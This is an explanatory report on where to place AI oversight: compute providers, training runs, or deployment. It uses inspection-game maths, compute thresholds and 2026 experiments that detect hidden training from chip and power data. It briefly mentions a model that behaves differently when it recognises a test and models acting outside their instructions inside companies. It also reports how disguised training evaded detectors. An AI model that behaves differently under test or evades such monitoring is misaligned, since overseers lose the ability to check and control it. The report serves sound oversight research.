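# Where in the AI pipeline oversight works best: compute providers, training runs or deployment

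## The three points of oversight and how to compare them

Companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models by running very large computations on specialised chips in data centres. They then test the models, use them in-house and sell access to them. Oversight means that someone other than the people doing this work can see it and stop it, and an oversight point is a place in the process where that is possible. Governments could place an oversight point at the companies that supply computing power, at the training runs that produce models, or at the release and use of finished models.

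None of these is the obvious choice. Early in the process, the activity is large, physical and controlled by few organisations, but observing the chips reveals little about what the resulting model will do. Later, the model's behaviour can be inspected, but by then copies and users may have multiplied. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) write that rules aimed near the chips are blunt because they restrict good and bad uses alike, while rules aimed near the user can be precise but require someone to monitor individual uses at scale. Knowledge is also scattered. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), developers know their models' failure modes but not how customers will use them. Deployers, the businesses that build a model into a product, know the setting but often have less technical skill. Users know their own purposes but may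 know nothing of the model's limits.

### From chip to user

The pipeline begins with chips. NVIDIA holds 80 to 95 per cent of the market for AI chip design, according to Curl and Rozenshtein. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. These firms and the governments that license their exports control this stage. An outsider can count chips and trace shipments, and a government can block a sale, but nobody can tell from a shipment what the buyer will use the chips to compute.

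Chips then go into data centres. Some developers own theirs, but most rent from a compute provider. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the rental market outside China. Data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power. The paper estimates that 20,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Providers have more information than satellite images show, because they already meter chip-hours and energy for billing. They can also cut off a customer immediately.

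The next step is pre-training, in which the developer runs a huge body of text through a model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that encode what it has learned, until it predicts text well. The developer's own staff control this step. The compute provider may notice a large and sustained job, but governments have usually learned of a new model only when its developer announced it. Halting pre-training prevents the model from being completed.

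The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the developer has the model attempt tasks and rewards success. This can greatly improve the model's reasoning. Outsiders have found this stage harder to detect because it used smaller computations spread over many rounds, but that is changing as the computations grow. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written in September 2025 with policy writers from Google DeepMind, put pre-training at 90 to 99 per cent of all training computation when the European Union drafted its AI Act. It estimated that computation for reasoning training was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up the majority. The developer can still stop at this stage, but it already has a working model that someone could steal or misuse.

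Internal testing and internal deployment come next, and outsiders see less of this stage than of any other. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. The system is already doing real work at this stage, often without the usual refusals, and it may be able to read the company's code, change experimental software or launch new training runs. No customers or journalists are using it, so regulators learn only what the company chooses to disclose. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that the most advanced future systems will run inside the companies that make them before they run anywhere else. Managers can still withhold such a model from the public, but that won't undo what it has already done inside the company.

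At release, the developer either keeps the parameters and sells access over the internet, or publishes them as an open-weight model that anyone can run and alter. Either way, the public can now examine the product. The developer can withdraw a model it hosts, but nobody can recall parameters once they are published.

Use is the last step and the largest in volume. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud division that 90 per cent of its workload consisted of running models rather than training them. The developer and deployer of a hosted model can keep logs, refuse requests and close accounts, but only the user controls an open-weight model on a private machine. Researchers, reporters and injured people can observe the effects, and their reports may prevent further harm.

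### Where the borders blur

Oversight at the compute provider covers who gets computing power and, broadly, what they use it for. Oversight of training runs covers what a developer is making and how. Oversight of release and use consists of a release gate, which is a check that a model must pass before outsiders may use it, and post-release monitoring for misuse or malfunction. These categories are based on roles, but one company can have several. Google rents out computing power, supplies data, trains models and sells applications built on them. A duty on providers to investigate their customers has a different effect when the customer is the provider's own research team.

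Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to chart these relations in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, using more than 13,000 public documents, and found about 9,700 organisations. They describe the result as a network with loops rather than a chain, in which a company can be a supplier in one relationship and a customer in the next. They acknowledge that the map omits private deals, so even the most thorough public count misses some dependencies.

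Compute providers supply the computing power for both training and deployment. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) points out that nearly all AI deployments rely on the big cloud companies for computation, storage and networks. A provider could therefore, in principle, oversee either stage, but the work would differ considerably. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that customers who train models tend to be large, identifiable firms with long-running jobs, whereas deployment involves huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by software. Monitoring those requests also affects the privacy of every person who makes one.

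Internal deployment doesn't fit under either training or release. A system that can call other systems, edit the code they depend on and start training runs is both a product in use and a tool for building the next product. Kwon and Casper conclude that no single checkpoint captures the combined risk. Fine-tuning also blurs the line between development and release, because a business that trains an open-weight model further moves a released model back into development, and the original maker may never know.

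### FLOP and compute thresholds

Much of the case for overseeing computing power, or "compute", rests on a comparison that Sastry and colleagues drew between it and the other ingredients of AI. Compute is detectable because large clusters need buildings and electricity, excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and quantifiable because chips have known speeds. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy once published. They add that a few firms control the supply of chips, which makes these properties easier to use for oversight. They also acknowledge that finding a data centre does not identify the models inside it, and that most data centres run plenty of ordinary software too.

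A training run's size is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. This total is different from a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of one NVIDIA A100, an older data-centre chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. A run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy about 53,000 such chips for a week, or 5,300 for ten weeks. Real runs need more chips or more time, because chips seldom reach their rated speed.

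A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP, and an American executive order, since revoked, used 10^26. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which give figures. These range from 10^22 FLOP, above which a developer would need a licence or have to accept monitoring, to 10^27, above which training would be illegal. Reaching the lower figure in a week would take about 53 A100 chips, and reaching the higher one would take about 5.3 million.

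Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as a first filter. They point out that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, that the calculation is easy, and that more compute has generally meant more capability. They accept that some models above the line will be harmless and some below it dangerous. They also argued for counting pre-training alone, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent to the total and at most about 14 per cent in large models they knew of. The growth of reinforcement learning has removed much of the basis for that argument.

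Epoch AI's article explains why total training compute has become a weaker guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 77 per cent on a test of graduate-level science questions, while GPT-4o, probably its base model, scored 48. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than a tenth of the original compute. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, can produce a capable model with a modest training total of its own. Tools such as a web browser add abilities after training has ended. In an illustrative example from Ansari, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might manage a task that calls for one trained with 10^26 by making many attempts at each answer. A training run could therefore fall well short of a threshold and still matter.

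One advantage of compute, according to Heim and Koessler, is that outsiders such as providers could verify how much was used. Two years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no existing regime had an independent technical way to confirm a reported total or detect an unreported run.

### Four dangers

An overseer might be looking for different things. One is an undeclared developer, which is a company, group or state that trains a powerful model without telling the authorities. Evidence of this can be found in chips, electricity use and invoices, but testing declared models won't reveal it.

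Oversight may also look for a dangerous capability, such as skill at designing pathogens or writing self-spreading malware. Even an open and well-meaning developer may build a model with such a capability, so somebody has to examine the model itself to find it. What the model can do may also change when a customer connects new tools. Sastry and colleagues stress that the harm need not match the scale of deployment, because a pathogen design produced on one machine can spread far beyond it.

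A model may also act outside its instructions, with no human intending harm. This can happen wherever a model has permission to take actions, including inside the company that built it. Sastry and colleagues think the risk may be worse there, since an internal system could access private code and its own parameters.

Last, a user with bad intent may use a lawful and well-tested model to cause harm. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that writing fraudulent emails takes the same skill as writing honest marketing copy. Only the context distinguishes the two, and that context does not yet exist during training. The dangers can also overlap, since a thief who copies a model's parameters becomes a user with bad intent who never had to pass a release gate.

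### Five measures

Coverage is the share of the relevant activity that passes through an oversight point. The relevant activity depends on the danger: it is every large training run, including secret ones, when the concern is undeclared developers, and every attempt at misuse, including those using private copies of open-weight models, when the concern is malicious users. The total amount of relevant activity is often unknown, so many coverage figures are estimates.

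The detection rate is the share of violations or dangers that a check catches among those passing through its point in the pipeline. Multiplying it by coverage gives the share caught overall. A check that catches 90 per cent of violations but covers only a third of the activity catches 30 per cent overall, which is less than a check that covers all the activity and catches half.

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that a check wrongly flags, and the burden it creates depends on how many cases are checked. At a rate of 1 per cent, an inspector who checks twenty harmless training runs a year would raise a false alarm about once every five years. The same rate applied to ten million harmless requests a day would produce 100,000 false alarms daily, more than any human staff could read.

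Timeliness is whether a warning leaves enough time to act. A provider can revoke access in minutes, whereas an export restriction takes a while to disrupt a business. A warning about an open-weight model is far more useful the day before release than the day after. Kwon and Casper raise the subtler problem that a company may alter an internal system continuously, so that a quarterly assessment describes a system that has since changed.

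A regulator would call a check precise if it burdens little harmless activity. (Statisticians use "precision" for the share of alarms that are correct.) Precision in the regulator's sense differs from the false-alarm rate because a check can burden people without accusing them. An identity check on every cloud customer takes time from all of them, even if it never flags an innocent one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) argues that compute thresholds are precise in this sense because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and they do so once or twice a year. A lower threshold would cover more developers, and so more harmless work.

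## What theory predicts about where to inspect

The share of violations a check catches is its coverage times its detection rate, so it can't exceed the coverage. In a hypothetical example, a check at compute providers covers 80 per cent of the training runs that break a rule and detects 95 per cent of those, so it catches 76 per cent of all violations. A release gate covers 60 per cent and detects 70 per cent of those, so it catches 42 per cent. Better detectors could not raise the providers' result above 80 per cent, because a fifth of the rule-breaking runs take place on chips that those providers don't control.

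A regulator could also run both checks. The combined result then depends on q, the share of the providers' misses that the release gate catches. The providers miss 24 per cent of violations, so the two checks together catch 76 + 24q per cent. If the checks fail independently, the gate catches the same share of the providers' misses as of all violations, so q is 0.42 and the total is about 86 per cent. If the same developers escape both checks, q is close to zero and the total is little more than 76 per cent.

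The two checks probably don't fail independently. A group that secretly trains a model on its own chips avoids the compute provider's check and has no reason to submit the model to a release gate, so one decision evades both. If the provider and the gate both rely on the developer's own figure for training compute, a false figure also defeats both.

A weak check that catches what the existing check misses can therefore add more than a strong one with the same blind spot. A whistleblower line that caught only 15 per cent of violations, all of them missed by the providers, would bring the upstream check's total to 91 per cent. That is more than adding the release gate would achieve, even if the gate's failures were independent of the providers'. A regulator can also link the checks. If providers report every large training run, the regulator knows to expect a model and can notice when the developer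 never submits one at the gate.

### When violators plan around the inspector

People who break rules move to avoid the inspector, unlike the violations discussed so far, which have been like faults on a production line. An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector with limited resources and another party who would profit from breaking a rule. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the subject to arms-control studies of the 1960s and surveys its later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. It starts from an ordinary statistical test, in which an inspector looks at data and decides whether to raise an alarm. The test becomes a game because the inspected party can manipulate the data.

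The simplest version yields a condition for deterrence. Let G be the gain from an undetected violation, F the penalty for a detected one and p the chance of detection. Obeying the rule gives a payoff of zero. Breaking it gives G with probability 1 − p and costs F with probability p, so the expected payoff is (1 − p)G − pF. A violation doesn't pay if this is zero or less, which rearranges to

p ≥ G/(G + F).

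If G is 100 and F is 25, the chance of detection must reach 0.8. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) use the same payoffs, in different notation, for nuclear inspections in *Inspection Games over Time*. They warn that inspectors can often estimate such gains and losses only very roughly, or not at all.

The same condition gives the smallest penalty that will deter a violation when the chance of detection is known. The penalties below are for a gain of 100 and the invented checks above.

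| Check | Chance of detection | Smallest penalty that deters |
|---|---|---|
| Release gate alone | 42% | 138 |
| Compute providers alone | 76% | 32 |
| Both, if failures are independent | 86% | 16 |

The table is optimistic because it uses the average chance of detection for every violator. A violator who plans ahead can choose a route outside the coverage, where p is zero. If renting chips from an uninspected foreign provider costs an extra 40, a developer with a gain of 100 still keeps 60, however good the detectors are elsewhere. For deliberate violators, the importance of a gap in coverage therefore depends on how much they must pay to reach it. The average is still the right measure for honest mistakes, since a developer whose model turns out to be dangerous did not pick a route to hide it. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test is more like a deliberate violator.

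In theory, a regulator can make up for poor detection with heavy fines. Raising F from 25 to 100 lowers the required chance of detection from 0.8 to 0.5. Curl and Rozenshtein doubt that this works as well in practice. They cite research on criminal deterrence which found that the certainty of punishment matters far more than its severity, and infer that spending on monitoring may do more than raising statutory penalties. Statutory penalties can also be small compared with what a developer could gain by breaking the rules. Curl and Rozenshtein mention that California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI developers, allows damages of up to $1 million. If a developer stood to gain $100 million by hiding a safety incident (again an invented figure), a $1 million penalty would deter it only if the chance of detection reached 99 per cent.

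False alarms also weaken deterrence because they make obeying the rule less attractive, and they may outnumber true alarms where violations are rare. In Avenhaus and Krieger's model, a false alarm lowers the operator's payoff even though the inspector later clears it up. If it lowers the payoff by 20 and happens to one honest developer in four, obeying the rule has an expected payoff of −5 instead of zero, and the chance of detection needed to deter violations rises from 0.8 to 0.84.

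### The value of early and unpredictable checks

The deterrence condition assumes that detection takes away the violator's gain, but a late check may leave it in place. If the violator keeps G and only pays F, the expected payoff is G − pF, and deterrence requires p to reach G/F. With a gain of 100 and a penalty of 25, deterrence is impossible because even a violator certain to be detected comes out 75 ahead. A compute provider that halts a training run denies the developer the model, whereas a fine imposed a year after release leaves the developer with a year's revenue and whatever its staff learned.

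Some gains build up gradually, as they would for a company that uses an undeclared model for its own research every day. Avenhaus and Krieger treat this case by making the gain proportional to the time before detection. The operator then obeys if the penalty is larger than the gain per unit of time multiplied by the expected time to detection. In one of their examples, the inspector visits once during the year, at the end of one of the first three quarters, and carries out a full check at the end of the year. If the visit never misses a violation, the best random schedule gives an expected detection time of 11/6 quarters, or five and a half months, so the penalty must exceed the gain from five and a half months of cheating.

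They also calculate the trade-off between frequent and thorough visits for a store with 100 sealed casks of spent nuclear fuel. To hold the expected detection time at two quarters, the inspector can check 84 seals in one visit, 50 in each of two visits, or 46 in each of three. A single visit requires the fewest checks in total, but it takes seven hours at five minutes a seal, and an inspector may have only two or three hours for such work in a day at the store. An outside evaluator with a fixed number of days at an AI company faces much the same choice.

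A predictable inspection schedule helps the violator. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector who has fewer visits than there are periods to cover, and an inspected party who can count the visits. Both sides randomise because their opponent could exploit a fixed plan. If the inspector always came in March, the violator would wait until April, and if the violator always acted in April, the inspector would come then.

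Under his formula, if a violator plans one violation in a year of four quarters and the penalty equals the gain, the violator's expected profit is 60 per cent of the gain with one inspection visit, 27 per cent with two, 7 per cent with three and zero with four. An inspector with only one visit should choose each of the first three quarters with a probability of one in five and the last with a probability of two in five. The last quarter is favoured because the violator can cheat freely for the rest of the year once the visit is over.

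The inspector does better still by announcing the odds of an inspection in advance and sticking to them, a tactic known as inspector leadership. In von Stengel's model, the other party then obeys for as long as any inspections remain. The inspector keeps the dates secret, but a release gate comes close to revealing them because the developer chooses when to submit the model. Compute providers have an advantage because they meter usage continuously for billing, so in principle they can inspect in every period and don't need to randomise.

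### Concentration and the upstream carbon tax

Economists who design carbon taxes also have to decide where to inspect. A government could tax every driver and householder on the fuel they burn, or tax coal, oil and gas where they enter the economy. Metcalf and Weisbach (2009), in *The Design of a Carbon Tax*, calculated that a well-designed tax could reach about 80 per cent of American emissions through a few thousand taxpayers, and almost 90 per cent at a modest extra cost. An earlier draft put the number of taxpayers needed for 80 per cent at fewer than 3,000. *Pro Growth Carbon Tax* (2019), a policy brief arguing for such a tax, gives about 2,300 collection points for 80 per cent and about 6,000 for close to 90 per cent.

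In the brief's round figures, the first 2,300 points bring in 80 percentage points of coverage, while the next 3,700 add only ten, so each later point adds about a thirteenth as much as an earlier one. Metcalf and Weisbach's rule is to widen the tax until the benefit of a further small expansion equals the extra cost of administration and compliance. A regulator could similarly lower a compute threshold until inspecting the next group of developers would cost more than it is worth. Metcalf and Weisbach also argue that no effective carbon tax could exempt coal, because coal accounts for so much of the carbon. An AI rule that covered rented chips but exempted the providers' own research teams would have a similar gap.

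Compute, like fuel, comes from few firms. Curl and Rozenshtein note that a concentrated industry is easier to regulate because regulators have fewer firms to monitor, and those firms have compliance staff and reputations to protect. They add that control over chips and cloud services is most valuable against people whom courts can't reach, such as foreign adversaries and anonymous criminals. A government that can't sue a foreign group may still be able to stop a domestic company from renting it chips.

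The comparison fails because the harm from a FLOP depends on how it is used, whereas a tonne of coal releases much the same amount of carbon dioxide whoever burns it. A tax official at the mine can therefore calculate the damage without knowing the customer. The same quantity of training compute can produce a medical model or a model that writes malware, and the compute provider may see little difference between the two jobs. Concentration supports the claim that upstream checks have high coverage at a low cost, but it doesn't support the 95 per cent detection rate in the invented example. A provider could plausibly reach that rate for large computations, but not for dangerous models.

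### Compute providers as gatekeepers

In legal theory, a gatekeeper is a third party who can prevent wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate, as an accountant can by declining to approve false accounts. *Gatekeepers* (1986), by the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman, sets out four conditions for holding gatekeepers responsible. There must be serious misconduct that workable penalties fail to deter, and gatekeepers must lack sufficient private reasons to prevent it. They must also be able and willing to stop it reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer can find in the market. Legal rules must be able to induce them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

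The condition that direct penalties fail holds for only some of a compute provider's customers. A shell company that rents chips for a hostile state has nothing to lose in court, so penalizing it directly is useless. But a large domestic developer is easy to find and has assets, so the government can punish it without involving its compute provider. For such developers, gatekeeping by the provider supplements ordinary enforcement.

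Providers have weak private incentives to police their customers, and often have commercial reasons not to. Because a provider charges for use, the largest and longest training runs bring in the most revenue. The provider may also have invested in the customer, or the customer may be its own research team. The deterrence condition therefore applies to providers too. If a provider would make $100 million from a contract and faces a $25 million penalty plus the loss of that profit for ignoring warning signs, the regulator needs an 80 per cent chance of finding out to deter it. Someone therefore has to inspect the provider, perhaps with covert test purchases.

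Small customers have the opposite problem. A university group or a start-up brings in little money, so if it is hard to vet, a provider with legal liability is safest turning it away. A badly designed duty could therefore make providers lenient with the largest training runs and harsh with the most harmless ones. Sastry and colleagues suggest excluding small-scale AI computing and non-AI computing from the controls, which would limit this effect.

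Providers can stop a customer at once, but the customer may own chips or move to a provider in a country with laxer rules. Curl and Rozenshtein expect strict controls to encourage this, and they think governments that want AI independence may build domestic clouds to escape American oversight. The scheme can fail even if a provider behaves perfectly, because Kraakman's condition concerns the wrongdoer's alternatives. Sastry and colleagues add the case of specialised models that are dangerous despite needing little compute. Their developers may never need a large provider.

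Compute providers' billing records already show who is running a large job and how large it is, but finding out what the job is for is much harder. It could require access to the customer's code or data, which developers regard as trade secrets. Curl and Rozenshtein also worry that officials with the power to cut off computing might use it against companies that the governing party dislikes.

### Why harm depends on context

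The main argument for downstream oversight is that upstream rules apply before the context that makes a use harmful is known, so they restrict harmful and harmless uses alike. Curl and Rozenshtein note that a model that can discuss virology in detail might help with a weapon or a vaccine, depending on who is asking and why. They accept that some outputs, such as child sexual abuse material, are harmful in any setting, and they think upstream restrictions suit those cases better. But they consider such harms rare, and point out that export controls on chips constrain climate modelling and medical research as much as weapons work.

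Suppose a hypothetical model will have 1,000 customers, three of whom will misuse it. An upstream authority that can't tell them apart must either allow all of them or stop the model, which would deprive 997 harmless customers. A downstream check that detects 70 per cent of misusers and flags 1 per cent of harmless customers by mistake would, on average, catch about two of the three misusers and wrongly flag about ten harmless customers.

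Whether the downstream check is the better choice depends on how much damage each misuser does. Without the check, stopping the model is worthwhile if one misuser does more than about 330 times as much harm as one harmless customer gets in benefit. With the check, an average of 0.9 misusers still get through, and the threshold rises to about 1,100 times. A ratio that high is hard to believe for fraudulent emails, but not for a pathogen that could start a pandemic. Disagreements about upstream control are often about this ratio and about whether the downstream check would really catch 70 per cent of misusers.

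Downstream checks also need someone to carry them out. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that precise rules on use can shift enforcement to businesses that lack the resources or incentives to do it. A deployer who knows the context could therefore detect more violations, but may not do so in practice.

### Preventing harm or paying for it afterwards

Governments can require safety measures before any harm occurs, or they can let injured people sue afterwards. The economist Steven Shavell, in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), compared the two by asking who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the full harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Liability has an advantage when private parties understand the risk better than regulators do. It is also cheaper in one respect, because courts act only after harm has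 happened, while regulators must inspect careful parties too. Prior regulation is better when the harm could exceed the party's assets, or when victims would struggle to identify or sue the party responsible.

AI developers usually know more about their models than a government agency does, which favours liability, but their limited ability to pay weakens that case. A company with $1 billion in assets loses the same $1 billion whether it causes $2 billion of damage or $200 billion, so liability beyond the first billion gives it no further reason to take care. Curl and Rozenshtein mention compulsory insurance and industry-wide compensation funds, modelled on American law for nuclear accidents, as ways to fill part of that gap. Insurance would pay victims and might also put a price on the riskiest models, but it can't reverse a death or an election result.

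Harm that never leads to a lawsuit is a larger problem for AI than for factories. An anonymous user can run an open-weight model on a private machine, and the victim may never learn which model was involved. Harm can also be spread across many people, none of whom loses enough to hire a lawyer. Curl and Rozenshtein note that such people would bear the harm first and then have to seek compensation through slow and uncertain proceedings. They add that a cyberattack on critical infrastructure may be over before any remedy can begin, whereas the effects of a biased lending system build up over years, which leaves time to respond.

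Shavell concluded that a complete solution would combine regulation with liability. Sastry and colleagues apply similar reasoning to computing power, and recommend restricting it only for risks serious enough to justify control in advance.

### Matching the arguments to the four dangers

The case for upstream oversight is strongest for undeclared developers. They act strategically, may be beyond the reach of courts and never submit a model for testing, but they do need chips. The concentration and gatekeeper arguments both support upstream oversight here, but displacement could weaken it. If strict rules drove away enough customers to cut providers' coverage from 80 to 55 per cent, the share caught would fall from 76 to 52 per cent, even if the detectors worked just as well. A regulator might therefore catch more with a lighter rule if it kept customers within coverage.

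For users with bad intent, the context argument favours checks on use, and so does the principle that responsibility belongs with whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that for deliberate misuse this may be the user, who chooses what to do with the model. Shavell's conditions weigh against relying on the user, because malicious users are often penniless, hidden or both. Developers and deployers of hosted models can limit misuse by refusing requests and closing accounts. They can't do this with open-weight models, which leaves a choice between a blunt restriction before release and very little restriction.

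Dealing with a model that acts outside its instructions falls mainly to the company running it. Curl and Rozenshtein think that developers and deployers are best placed to prevent unpredictable system failures, and Shavell's point about superior knowledge supports them. Compute providers would see only that their chips were in use. But liability depends on a victim who knows about the harm and sues. When the failure happens during internal deployment, the first victim may be the company itself, which has a strong reason not to disclose it. Avenhaus and Krieger's detection-time model suits this case better than a one-time check does, since both the benefit of using the AI system and the exposure to harm grow with each day of use.

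The arguments conflict most over dangerous capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen threatens severe and irreversible harm, so prevention should come early. But inspectors can't detect that capability from compute records, so they need a trained or partly trained model to examine. If the developer plans to publish the parameters, the inspection must also finish before release. That leaves a fairly narrow period, from late in training until the model first leaves the developer's control. The problem resembles quality control because most developers in this position are not hiding anything, but they may still benefit from incomplete testing, since a dangerous result could delay a profitable release. Inspectors therefore have to check how thoroughly the developer tested the model as well as what it found.

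## Experiments on detecting AI training from a data centre

A compute provider's billing records don't show whether a customer's chips are training a model, running one for users or simulating the weather. Workload classification is the attempt to infer this from outward signs such as power draw, without reading the customer's code or data. Most of the direct evidence on how well it works dates from 2026.

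The idea grew out of a broader proposal in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) to let governments verify that nobody had used a large stock of AI chips for a forbidden training run. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model parameters in its memory. Developers would keep a record of every training run, so that inspectors could check whether the recorded run would have produced that fingerprint. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, and inspectors would examine a random sample of them.

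Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would need to sample. A run of about 10^25 FLOP would occupy 314 of NVIDIA's H100 chips for a year at full speed. If the developer owns 100,000 chips, a randomly chosen chip has about a 0.3 per cent chance of holding evidence of the run. Inspecting 771 random chips gives about a 90 per cent chance of finding that evidence. A run of roughly 10^26 FLOP occupies more chips, so 60 inspections a year give the same chance of catching it.

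Shavit acknowledged that there was no straightforward way to tell whether an AI chip was training a neural network or doing other work, such as climate modelling. Until someone found one, he wrote, some chips would have to be exempt from the scheme.

### What training looks like from outside

To train a large model, chips process a batch of examples, exchange their results, adjust the model's parameters, and repeat this cycle many thousands of times. They draw less power while exchanging results than while computing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) puts the drop at about 30 per cent and the length of a cycle at about a second. All the chips in a run keep in step, so the whole building's power draw rises and falls with them. A system that serves users has a less regular pattern, because requests arrive at irregular times and the software keeps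 regrouping them.

Training also takes more energy than answering questions does for the same amount of text. In both cases the chips compute the model's output, but in training they must then work backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change. This backward step takes about twice as much computation as the first, so training takes about three times as much in total. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) regard this difference as the hardest sign to remove in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, because a developer who skips the backward step is no longer training the model.

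Adjusting the parameters causes a short dip in the electric current. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this dip was the most useful signal for distinguishing training from other workloads.

### Reading the chip, the cable and the meter

In a study published in June, Rahman and Tajdari read the counters built into NVIDIA's chips once a second. These counters report power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 ran finished models, and 185 were something else, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining or idling. Rahman and Tajdari then fitted a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to classify 30-second stretches of readings rather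 than whole jobs. On runs not used for fitting, it classified 98.2 per cent of stretches correctly, with a detection rate of 98.9 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent.

In 421 of the training runs, Rahman and Tajdari tried to disguise training as something else. They worked in five rounds, improving first the disguise and then the classifier. For the hardest disguises, they assumed an operator who had studied the inner workings of an earlier classifier. That classifier missed up to 94 per cent of such training. A retrained classifier caught all of it when its examples included the same disguise, and between 43 and 87 per cent when they didn't.

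Whether an overseer can trust these counters depends on who controls the machine. A provider that rents out chips runs the underlying system, so the customer can't easily tamper with its readings. But when a government inspector visits a provider that trains its own models, the provider could falsify the readings. Rahman and Tajdari accept that this kind of inspection would need tamper-resistant hardware.

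Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the problem in September by using a sensor that the inspector would own. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, running a model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data. Always guessing the most common class would have scored 55 per cent. However, the recordings of running models covered only processing prompts, not generating replies, which is a large part of what a commercial service does.

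Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of disguised training, using four methods that cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. When the classifier had not seen the method before, it still caught at least 99 per cent of training under three of them, but only 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth. An extra rule raised that to at least 98 per cent, but they wrote it with this method in mind, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how the probe would cope with an unfamiliar one.

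A regulator is more likely to get a meter onto a data centre's power supply than a clamp onto every chip. Kimpson and colleagues investigated this approach in October using simulated power traces. Their detector searches for a steady rhythm and follows it as it drifts, since real training speeds up and slows down. When set to flag 1 per cent of harmless five-minute traces, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training. The meter would have to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

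The strongest concealment they tested hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute windows, but an inspector can keep watching and combine weak evidence from many windows. Over a simulated day, the detector caught 87 per cent of 200 concealed runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent per run. Nearly all the remaining runs gave so little evidence that this test would not have flagged them however long it continued.

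In a small real training experiment, the operator also needed 93 per cent more compute to reach the same result while concealing the run. If that held for frontier models, a developer would need 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP to hide a run that should have taken 10^25. The extra compute reduces the gain in the deterrence condition. It also makes the run easier to find by other means, because under Shavit's formula a run of nearly twice the size needs only about half as many chip inspections. But the experiment used a model with 30 million parameters, and Kimpson and colleagues leave open whether concealment would require as much extra compute for frontier models.

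### From eight chips to a data centre

The largest machine in the June study had eight chips, the September study used one chip, and the October study used a simulated data centre. By the earlier estimate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy about 53,000 A100 chips for a week.

Larger training runs could be easier to detect. Chips that train together rise and fall together, so 10,000 of them produce a swing about 10,000 times as large as one chip. Unrelated fluctuations partly cancel, so 10,000 independent sources produce only about 100 times the fluctuation of one. The June results also suggest that size helps, since Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training when it used several chips at once.

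The variety of work in a real data centre is a bigger worry. Rahman and Tajdari say they did not test services with many simultaneous users or large data-processing jobs. Kimpson and colleagues based their model of training on published measurements, but they had to build their own model of ordinary AI services and have not compared it with real traces. They warn that some harmless work, such as running a model over a long batch of documents, also has a regular rhythm. A data centre that does a lot of such work could have a false alarm rate far above the simulated 1 per cent.

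There is already some evidence that classifiers work poorly outside the set-up they were developed on. In November, Kimpson (2026) took two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published and, in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested them on new recordings from another H200 set-up. One flagged every window in which a model was reading prompts, which is harmless. The other flagged only 2.4 per cent of those windows but missed all of one hidden training run. An inspector could not have predicted either failure from the classifiers' original accuracy. Differences in equipment and in the AI models may partly explain the failures, but an inspector would face such differences too.

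Neither the June nor the September study lists reinforcement learning among its types of training, although it may come to take up most of the computation. Much of that computation is the model generating attempts at a task, which probably looks a lot like serving users when seen from outside.

### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose a provider has 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are undeclared training and the other 9,990 are not training. At the rates in the June study, the classifier would flag about 10 of the training jobs and 3.06 per cent of the others, or about 306. About 3 per cent of those 316 flags would be correct.

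In Rahman and Tajdari's own tests, 97.4 per cent of flags were right. That share is higher than in the example, which uses the same classifier, because more than half of their test runs were training, compared with one in a thousand in the example. If the 10 developers used the hardest disguise, the classifier would catch about four of them and still flag the 306 harmless jobs, so little more than 1 per cent of flags would be right.

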